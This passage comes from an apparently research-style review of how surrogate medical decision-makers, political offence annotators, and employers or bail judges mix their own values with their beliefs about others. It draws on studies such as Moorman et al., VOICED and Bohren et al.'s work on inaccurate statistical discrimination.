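The coefficient b measures how much the predictions change with the patient's wish among surrogates who want the same thing for themselves. The coefficient c measures how much they change with the surrogate's own wish among surrogates whose patients want the same thing. Surrogates who always knew the patient's wish would have a b of 1 and a c of 0, even if they usually shared that wish. Surrogates who always predicted their own wish would have a b of 0 and a c of 1. Neither coefficient measures accuracy. Both would be 0 if surrogates answered "stop" for every patient, even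 though in Wisconsin that answer was more accurate than the surrogates' real predictions.

*Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) studied 60 students, each paired with a parent, and 361 outpatients and their surrogates. In both groups, the surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the wishes they were trying to predict.

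Moorman and colleagues estimated both coefficients with a structural equation model, which infers a person's real preference from what her answers to different questions have in common, since each answer reveals it imperfectly. The coefficient was 0.870 on the surrogate's own preference and 0.167 on the spouse's. If two surrogates' own preferences differed by 10 points and their spouses' preferences were the same, their predictions would differ by about 8.7 points. If only the spouses' preferences differed by 10 points, the predictions would differ by about 1.7 points.

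The two preferences together left 37% of the variation in predictions unexplained. Part of the remainder was linked to the surrogate's own answer in the same scenario. Her prediction resembled that answer more than her general preference could explain. She may have been projecting specific views about pain or impairment, but a habit of picking the first option offered, which is a reporting error, would have the same effect.

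The regression shows that the surrogate's own wish matters, but it does not separate projection from paternalism. In the model of Alice's ratings, the two affect a rating only through the product w(1 − p), where w is the weight on the judge's belief and p is the share of her own values that she projects. Suppose that this model holds for the Wisconsin couples and that, given the spouse's wish, a surrogate's other evidence about her spouse is unrelated to her own wish. A coefficient of 0.87 on her own wish then implies that w(1 − p) = 0.13. She may sincerely report a belief that is 87% projection (w = 1, p = 0.87), or she may project nothing and give her belief about her spouse only 13% of the weight (w = 0.13, p = 0). The interviewers asked what the spouse would want, so a surrogate who took the question literally would have a w near 1, but the data do not confirm that surrogates took it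 literally.

Surrogates can also misjudge their own wishes, since healthy people often misjudge what they would want in severe pain. Moorman and colleagues cite evidence that people who decide for others first decide for themselves and then adjust for the differences. A surrogate who is wrong about her own wishes will therefore carry the mistake into her prediction for her spouse, even if she adjusts correctly for every difference between them.

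### Studying only the wrong predictions

*Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions* (Marks and Arkes, 2008) used data from seriously ill hospital patients and looked only at pairs in which the surrogate had predicted the patient's wishes wrongly. In 144 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted doctors to attempt resuscitation, and in 294, about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain. The wrong prediction matched the surrogate's own wish for the patient in 62.5% of the resuscitation cases and 88.4% of the cases about extending life or relieving pain.

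What the relative acting as judge wants for the patient is closer to her "own values" in the model than what she would choose for herself. A daughter might refuse resuscitation for herself but want it for her father. If she says that he would want it, her statement reflects what she wants for him.

The percentages describe how errors arise, but they do not measure how often surrogates' wishes mislead them. Marks and Arkes selected only wrong predictions, which left out every surrogate whose own wish had led her to the right answer. In 54 of the resuscitation cases, the wrong prediction also differed from the surrogate's wish. Because there were only two options, these surrogates' wishes must have matched the patients', and they would have been right if they had simply said what they wanted for the patient.

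### The case for projecting

Suppose that in 80% of couples, both partners want the same treatment. A wife who knows nothing else about her husband's wishes, and always answers with her own, will be right 80% of the time. That is better than the 68% accuracy reported for surrogates in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues. If we regressed the predictions of surrogates like her on their own wishes and the patients' wishes, the regression would put all the weight on their own. A strong link between surrogates' predictions and their own wishes therefore doesn't prove that their judgment is bad.

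Even a surrogate with further evidence may be right to predict her own wish. Suppose the wife would want treatment stopped, but her husband once made a remark suggesting that he would want it to continue. Suppose also that such remarks correctly indicate a person's wish 70% of the time, whatever the couple's wishes are. Before she considers the remark, the odds that he wants to stop are 4 to 1. The remark multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7, giving about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%, so "stop" is still the best prediction. If every surrogate had evidence of this quality and used it perfectly, none would change her answer, and the regression would make it look as if they knew nothing about their spouses. Researchers who asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no would see the difference, because the wife's confidence would have fallen from 80% to 63%.

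A 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch, which Moorman and colleagues describe, supports this defence. Hoch asked people to make predictions about others on subjects other than health. A substantial minority would have been more accurate if they had assumed that others were like themselves and ignored all their other information. Projection also spares surrogates a difficult mental task, and some use it knowingly. In interviews that Moorman and colleagues cite, some surrogates preferred it to relying on conversations or a living will.

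Projection is reasonable to the extent that one person's wishes predict the other's. Among the Wisconsin couples, they predicted little. Spouses agreed in 70.8% of the pain cases, but randomly paired husbands and wives would have agreed in about 67%, because most people gave the same answer. The published percentages imply that only about 29% of surrogates who would continue treatment themselves had a spouse who would too, so such a surrogate should have predicted "stop". On the model's continuous scale, the best prediction from the surrogate's own preference alone would have risen by about 0.27 points for each point of that preference, but the actual predictions rose by 0.87. These surrogates projected about three times as much as their similarity to their spouses justified, though they may not have known how most people would answer.

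The defence implies that projection does less harm when the surrogate resembles the patient. Moorman and colleagues suggest that a patient who wants an accurate substituted judgment should choose a surrogate as similar to her as possible. This helps the patient but makes it harder for a learner to tell whether the surrogate knew the patient's wish or repeated her own, since either would produce a correct prediction when the two want the same thing. To distinguish them, the learner needs pairs who want different things.

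### Predicting for a partner and choosing for a partner

So far the surrogate has answered one question about herself and one about the patient. A third question, about what she would choose on the patient's behalf, can show whether she acts on her belief about the patient's wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked all three questions of 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships.

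Participants imagined having an illness that would kill them without a burdensome treatment. The treatment would restore their current health if it worked, but would leave them bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other if it failed. The researchers lowered the chance of success in steps from 90% to 10% and recorded the point at which each participant stopped accepting the treatment. Participants chose for themselves, predicted their partner's choices, and chose for their partner, in random order.

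On average, they predicted that their partners would accept about as much risk of a bad outcome as they would themselves. The difference was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But when they chose for their partners, they accepted the treatment at a chance of success 4.8 points lower than they thought their partners would, and 6.7 points lower than they would for themselves. For example, a woman who follows the average pattern and would accept the treatment for herself at a 50% chance of success predicts that her partner would accept it at about 48%, but she accepts it for him at about 43%.

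If she had simply been acting on her prediction, the last two numbers would be the same. Projection cannot explain the gap, because it affects her belief about his wishes, which her prediction already reflects. Something other than that belief must have influenced her choice. Similarly, in the payment-plan experiments by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, people's beliefs about what others would choose did not account for the restrictions they imposed.

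Batteux and colleagues then regressed the choice for the partner on the other two answers. The coefficient was 0.700 on the prediction and 0.313 on the participant's own choice. These add up to almost 1, as they would if people took a weighted average with w at about 0.7. But a weighted average alone can't explain the choices, because it would lie between 48 and 50, and the average choice for a partner was about 43. The weights describe how people differed from one another, but don't capture a general shift towards more treatment.

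Asking Alice about herself helped only if she applied the same values to Bea. That assumption failed here because many participants wanted a treatment for their partners that they would have refused for themselves.

The three questions do not show why a woman chooses more treatment for her partner, because different motives can produce the same answers. Tunney and Ziegler's model includes both a benevolent perspective, which concerns what the other person should do, and an egocentric one, which concerns what the surrogate wants. The woman may think survival is better for her partner, which is paternalism in the sense used here, or she may not want to lose him. The participants feared their partners' deaths more than their own, and surrogates in earlier interviews had said they found it hard to ignore their wish to keep the person alive.

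The results also don't show whether projection misled anyone. The participants predicted choices like their own, but couples may really be alike, and Batteux and colleagues did not ask the partners what they would choose. A researcher needs the surrogate's three answers to separate projection from paternalism, and also needs the patient's answer to find out whether the projection was a mistake.

### When the surrogate already knows the patient's wish

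Another way to isolate the judge's own values is to tell her what the patient wants. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) asked American adults what someone should choose for their unconscious 85-year-old spouse. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had asked for life-extending treatment, had asked for comfort care, or had been unsure or never considered the question.

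Some respondents overrode the patient's instructions. They were more likely to ignore a request for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and more likely to choose such treatment against the patient's wishes if the patient did not have dementia. The scenario stated the request, so respondents could not have misread it. Paternalism is the natural explanation, but a respondent might instead have thought that a patient who wrote the instructions while healthy would want something else after developing dementia.

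When the patient had been unsure, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves. Either projection or paternalism would explain this.

Real surrogates also differ over which standard to apply. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people with experience as surrogates about software that would predict a patient's wishes. Five said they would not use it, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found family members predicted more accurately when specifically told to use substituted judgment. A learner that treats every surrogate's decision as a prediction of the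 patient's wishes will therefore misread many of them. Asking surrogates specifically what the patient would choose can partly prevent this.

Better information about the patient seems to help less than one would expect. In the study by Batteux and colleagues, couples who had discussed the end of life felt that they knew more about each other's wishes, and people who felt this were more confident in their choices. But the choices they made for their partners were no closer to what they predicted their partners would want. In Wisconsin, discussions did not make predictions more accurate or reduce the weight of the surrogate's own wish. Some other studies did find an improvement. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one from 1994 in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But if a surrogate bases her prediction mostly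 on her own wish, new evidence about the patient can do little to change it.

### What a calibration sample makes possible

The patients in these studies gave their own answers, so a learner can use the studies as calibration samples as well as to measure accuracy.

The learner can sort the pairs by what the surrogate predicted and what she wanted for herself, then count how many patients in each group wanted treatment stopped. Suppose 100 surrogates would continue treatment themselves and predict that the patient would too, but 60 of those patients want to stop. For a new surrogate who gives the same two answers, the best estimate is a 60% chance that the patient wants to stop, even though the surrogate predicted that the patient would continue. If predictions that went against the surrogate's own wish were right more often, the learner could give them more weight.

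This method does not require the learner to know w or p, or whether the surrogate's own values entered through projection or paternalism. It also does not need the earlier assumption that Alice's beliefs follow Bea's preferences, because the sample connects statements directly to wishes. However, it corrects only for the average surrogate. If Tunney and Ziegler are right that the weights vary from one person and occasion to another, some surrogates will need a different correction. A learner could estimate one for a particular surrogate by comparing her statements with the patient's wishes many times. For example, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, had 64 families work through 24 medical scenarios. Asking more relatives did not help much in that study, where group decisions by the family were about as accurate as those of a single surrogate.

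Patients' wishes can also be predicted from other patients' answers, without a surrogate. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use large surveys to find which treatments people of a given age, background and outlook tend to want, then apply the results to a patient who could not answer. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version to use machine learning, based on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its best models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy. All three models were more accurate than the same people's partners. This comparison is fairer than one with surrogates' 68% average, which comes from other studies that asked different questions.

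A language model can learn from the patient's own answers instead. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict the others. It predicted about 70% of them correctly in the first two experiments. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, and more questions added little. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues propose training a model on material specific to the patient, which could include her own writing.

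The proposal responds in part to the objection, described in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, that a decision that respects a patient's autonomy should follow from her own values, not from correlations between age or income and treatment choices. The public may share this objection. When Frey and colleagues asked 618 people how they would want such decisions made, a statistical rule based on similar patients was among the least popular options.

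A statistical predictor has no relationship with the patient to protect and does not need a relative's judgment, so there is no need to separate a relative's values from her beliefs about the patient. Its predictions depend entirely on what other patients, or the same patient earlier, have said.

### Patients who can no longer answer

Doctors need surrogates and predictors for patients who cannot speak for themselves, and no calibration sample includes those patients. A learner who applies the sample to them assumes that

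P(t | r, v, patient can answer) = P(t | r, v, patient cannot answer)

Here t is the patient's wish, r is the surrogate's prediction and v is the surrogate's own wish. The equation requires a given pair of answers from the surrogate to be equally good evidence in both situations. Researchers can estimate the left side but cannot observe the right side because, as Frey and colleagues point out, an incapacitated patient's current preferences are by definition unknowable.

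The assumption may not hold. Moorman and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of participants changed their wishes about life-sustaining treatment within two years. Their review of other work suggests that as people become sicker, they tend to care less about prolonging life and more about its quality. A surrogate who perfectly remembered an old conversation could therefore be wrong about the patient's current wishes. Surrogates may change as well. A husband answering a survey knows that his answer won't affect his wife's care, but if she is later in intensive care, he may be choosing whether she dies that week.

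In Wisconsin, surrogates were about as accurate, and relied on their own wishes about as much, whether or not the spouse had a serious illness such as cancer or heart disease. This makes it more plausible that results from healthy people carry over to sick people who can still answer, but leaves open whether they carry over to people who cannot. In the dementia studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement between patients and surrogates was 71%, close to the general average, but results ranged from 33% to 100%.

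Whether the assumption holds also depends on which wish the learner is trying to recover. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes substituted judgment as a way to respect the values the patient held when she was last autonomous. On that view, her earlier answers are good evidence of what the surrogate should predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes a patient's preferences about her future health from the preferences of the person she will be by then. If the later preferences should decide her treatment, even an accurate record of the earlier ones may give the wrong answer.

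Asking patients who recover is a limited test of whether surrogates predicted their wishes correctly. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of prediction models, warns that these patients' answers suffer from hindsight bias, because they already know how the treatment turned out. The test also excludes patients who died after a surrogate refused treatment.

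## Annotators who say what another political group finds offensive

A surrogate predicts one person's wishes, but a company that moderates online comments may want to know how whole groups would react, including groups to which few of its annotators belong. Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested how well annotators can predict such reactions. They took 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC and had about 20 Americans judge each one. Each annotator said how offensive she found the comment and how offensive she thought people with other political identities would find it. The researchers call these predictions vicarious offence and the dataset VOICED.

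The annotators were predicting offence, a reaction that isn't quite a preference, because people can find a comment offensive and still want it allowed on social media. Democrats and Republicans each wanted only 23% of the general comments they found offensive kept off social media, and Independents wanted 17% kept off. But the learner's problem is the same as with preferences, because a Democrat has to guess at reactions that Republicans know firsthand.

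### Nine sets of answers

The researchers recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a pilot study, 66% of the annotators were Democrats, so for the full study they reserved at least six places per comment for each of the three political groups. Annotators in each group gave their own answers and predicted those of the other two groups. This produced three sets of personal answers and six sets of predictions, which the researchers call the nine vantage points.

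For each vantage point, they took the majority answer on each comment. They could then check what Republicans and Independents said about Democrats against the majority answer Democrats gave for themselves. For example, one commenter wrote that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison. Republicans found this offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents did not. The Republicans may have been projecting, or they may have misjudged Independents for some other reason.

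### How well the groups predicted one another

About half of the comments were on general topics, and the rest contained the word "gun" or "abortion". On the general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed most about what offended them personally, with a kappa of 0.43. Their majorities gave the same answer on 84% of these comments, but each group called more than 80% of them offensive, so chance would have produced 72% agreement. A chart elsewhere in the paper shows a kappa of 0.32 for the two groups, perhaps because the chart covers all the comments.

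According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for VOICED Dataset*, the researchers counted every answer except "not at all offensive" as offensive, which partly explains the high rate of offence. A comment that most people found slightly offensive therefore counts the same as one they found very offensive.

Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting what the other groups find offensive and the hardest group to predict. Readers can also use the paper's published figures to compare each group's predictions with its own reactions.

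| Predictors | Target | Kappa: predictions and target's answers | Kappa: predictors' own reactions and target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |

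A learner who ignored the predictions and used the predictors' own reactions would have done about as well. The two columns never differ by more than 0.04, and each kappa has a roughly calculated margin of error of about ±0.08. Calling every comment offensive would also have worked well. That rule matches the Republican majority on 80.7% of comments, while Democrats' predictions matched that majority on 80.0%. Independents predicting Democrats beat the rule by the most, with 86.2% against 81.8%.

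The table also makes it seem less likely that Republicans predicted poorly because they lacked insight. Republicans predicted Democrats about as well as Democrats predicted Republicans. Democrats and Independents predicted each other better, but their own reactions were also more similar.

On the more divisive topics, most of the agreement disappeared. For comments about guns, every kappa between a group's predictions and the target's answers was between −0.04 and 0.04. The groups' personal reactions to those comments also agreed no better than chance.

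Predictors can agree with one another and still be wrong. On the general comments, Democrats and Independents agreed more with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49) than either group agreed with the Republicans themselves. The abortion comments showed a more extreme pattern. Republicans and Independents agreed with a kappa of 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched the Democrats' answers no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A company that hired only Republicans and Independents would have received consistent answers about Democrats and might have assumed they were accurate. These two groups also had fairly similar personal reactions to the abortion comments (0.36), so both may have projected those reactions onto Democrats, but they may equally have shared a stereotype.

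The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model since replaced by much more capable ones. They prompted it to answer as a registered member of one party and predict how offensive a member of another would find a comment. Its answers hardly changed with the parties named in the prompt, and agreed with one another at kappas of 0.8 to 0.9. This suggests that GPT-3.5 did not model each group separately. Its answers agreed with the human predictions at kappas of only 0.1 to 0.2, but this does not show that it was less accurate than people, because the comparison was with other predictors and not with the targets' own answers.

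### A second analysis with a different ranking

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the same dataset and concluded that Democrats were the worst at predicting other groups. They compared majority answers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. Democrats' predictions about Republicans scored 0.247, while Independents' scored 0.354. Republicans also predicted Independents better than Democrats did.

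The choice of comments probably explains some of the conflict. The claim that Republicans predicted worst is based on the general comments, whereas the later analysis covered the whole dataset. On the abortion comments, Republicans and Independents had some success predicting each other (0.18 and 0.15), but Democrats predicted both groups no better than chance.

The scores also depend on a few annotators. When Pandita and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 25 annotators whose answers agreed least with other people's, the Democrats' score for predicting Independents rose from 0.268 to 0.353, close to the Republicans' 0.372. Removing such annotators reduces reporting error if they were careless, but some may have been sincere people with unusual reactions. A learner should therefore be cautious about either ranking.

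Members of the same group barely agreed about what offended them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.139 among Republicans, 0.176 among Democrats and 0.208 among Independents. When Independents predicted what Republicans would find offensive, their individual answers matched individual Republicans' answers slightly better (0.163) than Republicans matched one another. Some of the predictors' apparent failure may therefore be because Republicans often had no shared reaction to predict.

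### What a group average hides

Predictions about a group are easier to check than predictions about a particular person. Researchers can compare annotators' predictions about Republicans with the answers of any sample of Republicans, collected in the same survey. Medical researchers, by contrast, have to recruit each patient together with her own surrogate.

A small sample is a rough check, however. Suppose that 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive, and an annotator correctly says that most would. If the researchers drew six Republicans at random, a majority of the six would be offended only 54% of the time. The six would split evenly 28% of the time, and most would not be offended in the remaining 18%. When a group is this closely divided, even an annotator who knew it perfectly would often appear wrong. The people who take surveys on Mechanical Turk may also differ from other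 members of their party.

The average also doesn't show whether an annotator knows people in the other group or is relying on a stereotype. Suppose one Democratic annotator grew up among Republicans and thinks about how her uncle and old neighbours would take a comment. Another knows no Republicans and assumes that any insult to Trump offends them all. If a particular insult to Trump offends most Republicans, both annotators are right, and the majority answer gives the learner no reason to trust one more than the other. The difference would matter if the learner used their answers to decide what to show an individual Republican.

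Pandita and colleagues discuss a comment that insulted Democrats and predicted that people would soon count abortions as Covid deaths. Someone relying on the stereotype that people resent attacks on their own side would have correctly predicted that most Democrats would be offended. But about a third of the Democrats were not, and the comment offended a larger share of Republicans (78%) and every Independent who rated it. These percentages are rough because they come from only a few annotators. To test how much an annotator knows about Democrats, a researcher could ask her what percentage of them would be offended. A harder test would be to show her some of one Democrat's answers and ask her to predict the rest.

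### Separating an annotator's own offence from her picture of the group

The published tables are not enough to determine how much annotators relied on their own reactions. Democrats' predictions about Republicans were wrong on about 20% of the general comments, and their own reactions would have been wrong about as often if used as predictions. Democrats may have almost always predicted their own reaction, making the same errors in both cases. Or they may have often predicted something different, correcting about as many errors as they introduced. Based on the tables, the Democratic majority's prediction could have differed from its own reaction on anywhere from 2% to 39% of these comments.

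The underlying data include much more information, including a file, described on Hugging Face, that links each annotator's personal rating of a comment to her two predictions about the same comment. A researcher could use it to refit the surrogate equation, replacing the patient's wish with the share of the target group offended, and the surrogate's own wish with the annotator's own offence. Each annotator would have her own constant in the equation, to absorb any personal habit of calling things offensive. As with surrogates and patients, the most useful cases would be those in which the two sides differ, such as the 20% of general comments on which the Democratic and Republican majorities disagreed.

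The results would still need a correction, because six or seven people give only a rough estimate of how many Republicans are offended. An annotator's own offence also indicates how nasty the comment is, so the equation would give it some of the weight that belongs to the Republicans' real reaction. That would make annotators look more self-centred than they are. The structural equation model that Moorman and colleagues used for married couples addresses a similar problem.

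VOICED also has an advantage over the surrogate studies, because every annotator judges two targets. Suppose that a Democratic annotator predicts r_R for Republicans and r_I for Independents. As in Alice's case, w(1 − p) is the weight on s, her picture of each group apart from projection. If w and p are the same for both groups, subtracting one prediction from the other removes her own reaction:

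r_R − r_I = w(1 − p) · (s_R − s_I) + error

For example, suppose she finds a comment extremely offensive, a 5 on a five-point scale. Apart from projection, her evidence suggests that Republicans would rate it 1 and Independents 3. If w(1 − p) is one half, she predicts 3 for Republicans and 4 for Independents. The difference between her predictions has the right sign but is half as large as the one in her evidence. If she had relied on her own reaction alone, she would have predicted 5 for both.

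The learner can therefore see which group she thinks is more easily offended. But even a learner who knew her personal rating could not rule out that she ignored her own reaction and that her evidence actually suggested 3 and 4. The assumption that w and p are the same for both groups is also doubtful, since a Democrat might project more onto Independents, whom she may see as more like herself.

As with the surrogates, a learner could still correct the predictions of an average annotator, because the targets' answers are available.

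### Annotators who apply a standard

The model of Alice's ratings doesn't account for the specific questions that many annotators answer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators who judge AI output typically answer a narrower question than what they would prefer as users, such as how well a response follows its instructions or whether it is harmless. Philosophers call such an answer a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, which a vegetarian could make about a steak when judging a barbecue contest.

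Tan and colleagues apply the argument to ratings of toxic and harmful text. If they are right, a rating needs a fourth ingredient:

r(x) = w₁ · m(x) + w₂ · v(x) + w₃ · k(x) + e(x)

The new term, k(x), is the item's score on the standard as the annotator understands it, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a company's guidelines class every swear word as toxic. An annotator who doesn't mind swearing, and thinks most readers don't either, may still mark a comment as toxic because the guidelines require it. A learner using the original model would conclude that she dislikes swearing or thinks readers do. If all the annotators follow the guidelines, they will agree with one another, but we can't learn from their agreement what any reader finds offensive.

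The argument depends mainly on what annotators are asked, but people do not always answer the question as asked. VOICED asked annotators for their personal reactions, which should make them less likely to apply an outside standard, but they still had to decide what "offensive" means. When a general comment contained a particular strong swear word, Republicans called it offensive 94% of the time and Democrats 88%. Democrats also marked as offensive a comment that played down Covid deaths without swearing. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that this comment may have conflicted with the Democrats' liberal views. Some annotators may have been applying a rule about bad language while others were objecting to an opinion.

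A written standard has the same weakness, because an annotator deciding whether a remark is "harmful" may fall back on her own values. Tan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, an AI system trained on their majority judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One of their suggestions is to choose annotators from the people the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it. In many cases, the people targeted by a remark would then judge it instead of third parties.

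A learner who has to rely on judges could give the same annotators different guidelines for the same comments. If an annotator marks a joke as toxic under one set of guidelines and acceptable under another, the guidelines probably caused the change, since she had no reason to change her own values or her picture of the readers.

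## Employers who score workers and judges who set bail

Economists have studied how to separate an evaluator's values from her beliefs in hiring and bail decisions. An employer who offers a wage estimates how productive a worker will be, and a judge who sets bail estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The unknown is productivity or risk instead of a preference, but the problem has the same form. The decision reflects both the evaluator's taste, meaning how much she wants to hire or release this kind of person, and her belief about what the person will do, which may be false.

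Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, distinguish three reasons why an employer might treat equally qualified people from two groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, she dislikes hiring members of one group, whatever she thinks of their work. In accurate statistical discrimination, she can't observe each worker's productivity, so she relies on a correct belief that one group is less productive on average. In inaccurate statistical discrimination, she relies on a wrong belief about the group, which may come from a stereotype or a lack of information. For example, she may know the average ability of everyone in a group without knowing that only its ablest members apply to her firm.

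Whether an employer is mistaken about a group or dislikes it matters for policy, because correct information might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Economists sometimes defend statistical discrimination as "efficient" when it rests on accurate beliefs, but that defence fails if the beliefs are false.

### One gap, many explanations

Suppose that two groups of workers are equally productive, and an employer offers members of one group 10 points less. In the simplest model, her taste and her belief add up:

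wage gap = taste against the group + believed productivity gap

The gap fits an employer with a taste of 10 and correct beliefs. It also fits an employer with a taste of 0 who falsely believes that the group is 10 points less productive, one with a taste of 4 who underrates the group's work by 6, or one with a taste of 15 who overrates it by 5.

Bohren and colleagues call the combinations of tastes and beliefs that produce the same discrimination an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with economists' indifference curves, which show equally good bundles of goods. Data on the employer's decisions can show which curve she is on but not which combination on it is hers.

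Their full model describes an employer who sees a test score before she decides whether to hire. She hires a worker if his score is at least

s = u + (τ/η)(u − µ)

Here u is the lowest expected productivity she will accept from the worker's group, and µ is what she believes the group's average productivity to be. The ratio τ/η is the weight she gives the group average relative to the test. It is higher if she thinks members of the group are similar, and lower if she thinks the test is precise.

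In one of the paper's numerical examples, τ/η is 0.25. The employer believes that men's average productivity is 5 and requires an expected productivity of 6 from them, so a man needs a score of 6.25. A woman needs 6.75. This may be because the employer believes women are just as productive on average but requires an expected productivity of 6.4 from them, or because she applies the same standard of 6 to everyone but believes women's average is only 3. She could also require a higher score because she thinks the test is less reliable for women, so even a learner who knew she had no taste against women could not tell which belief was responsible.

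### Why the truth about the workers is not enough

Researchers often try to settle the question with an outcomes-based test, which compares how evaluators treat each group with how the group actually performs. A study of lending, for example, might compare approval rates with default rates. If the evaluator's beliefs are accurate, the researcher can substitute the group's true average for the average she believes it has, and so identify her taste.

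Suppose women's true average in the hiring example is 4.5. A researcher who assumes the employer's beliefs are accurate will calculate that she demands 6.3 from women and 6 from men, and will conclude that she has a moderate taste against women. If she instead believes women's average is 3, she has no such taste. If she believes it is 5, her taste is stronger than the researcher thinks, because she demands 6.4. The outcomes do rule out an employer with accurate beliefs and no taste, who would have required a score of 6.375. This employer must therefore have a taste, a false belief or both.

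With surrogates and annotators, the learner can use the targets' own answers to correct an average judge's predictions without knowing what distorted them. A learner could correct wage offers in the same way using the workers' true productivity, but to learn the employer's values, it would also need to know what she believed about the workers.

Few economists had considered whether discrimination might come from inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination, 49 tested whether it came from tastes or beliefs, and only seven tested whether the beliefs might be inaccurate. The term "racially biased" can also obscure the difference between tastes and inaccurate beliefs. In a correction to their 2018 article on bail decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020)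 explain that they call a judge racially biased if accurate statistical discrimination alone cannot explain her decisions. That definition covers both a judge who dislikes Black defendants and one who wrongly thinks they are more dangerous.

### The hiring experiment

To show how much the assumption of accurate beliefs can matter, Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 people from the United States and India to act as workers and answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the most she would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave the worker's age, gender and country, along with details such as a favourite film.

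The researchers then picked one of the 20 workers and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was higher than the price, she hired the worker at that price and earned one cent for every question the worker had answered correctly. Her offer affected whether she hired the worker but not what she paid. An employer who cared only about her expected earnings therefore did best to offer one cent for each question she expected the worker to have answered correctly.

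Employers offered higher wages to Indians than to Americans and to men than to women. They also offered slightly more to younger workers than to older ones, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers then asked employers to estimate each group's average score. The last two columns below show the taste a researcher would infer by subtracting either the true score gap or the gap employers believed in from the wage gap.

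| Comparison | Wage gap | True score gap | Believed score gap | Taste inferred from true scores | Taste inferred from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indians over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 | 2.79 | −0.58 |
| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Younger over older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

Employers wrongly believed that Indian workers had scored higher, and this belief more than accounts for the wage gap, leaving a slight taste against Indian workers. A researcher with only the wages and the true scores would instead conclude that employers had a substantial taste for them.

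The last column is negative in every row, so employers always paid the two groups more equally than their beliefs implied. They may have wanted to be fair, which is a value but not a dislike of men or the young. They may also have been cautious about losing money. Bohren and colleagues warn that economists often use "taste" to mean prejudice, which can be wrong when the taste makes treatment more equal.

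The beliefs explain average wage gaps much better than they explain individual offers. The correlation between what an employer believed about a group and what she offered its members was only 0.10 to 0.15. A learner would need better data to infer one employer's taste.

### Asking for beliefs and correcting them

Eliciting beliefs works if people report them honestly and the researcher asks about everything that matters. An employer who has just offered women less might persuade herself that they are worse at maths, or claim to think so to look reasonable. Bohren and colleagues checked for this by offering half the employers large rewards for accurate answers. The answers hardly changed, which makes it less likely that employers were deliberately misreporting. But an employer who had convinced herself of a false belief would report it with or without a reward, and the researcher would then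 count her taste as a belief. Evaluators with something to gain from a particular answer have a further reason to misreport.

The researchers also asked only about averages. In the full model, an employer's decision also depends on how much she thinks workers vary and how much she trusts the test. Few people can describe such beliefs precisely.

The second remedy is to give evaluators correct information and see whether they change their behaviour. Bohren and colleagues told the employers each group's true average and had them make offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians fell from 2.14 to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69, although the evidence for this change is weaker. Employers had underestimated the true gender gap, so accurate information made them discriminate more against women.

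The part of the Indian premium that disappeared probably came from a false belief. The rest could reflect either a taste or a belief that employers had only partly revised, because Bohren and colleagues did not ask for beliefs a second time. They suggest that a false belief rooted in dislike would not change in response to information, but an employer who simply distrusted the figures would also keep their belief.

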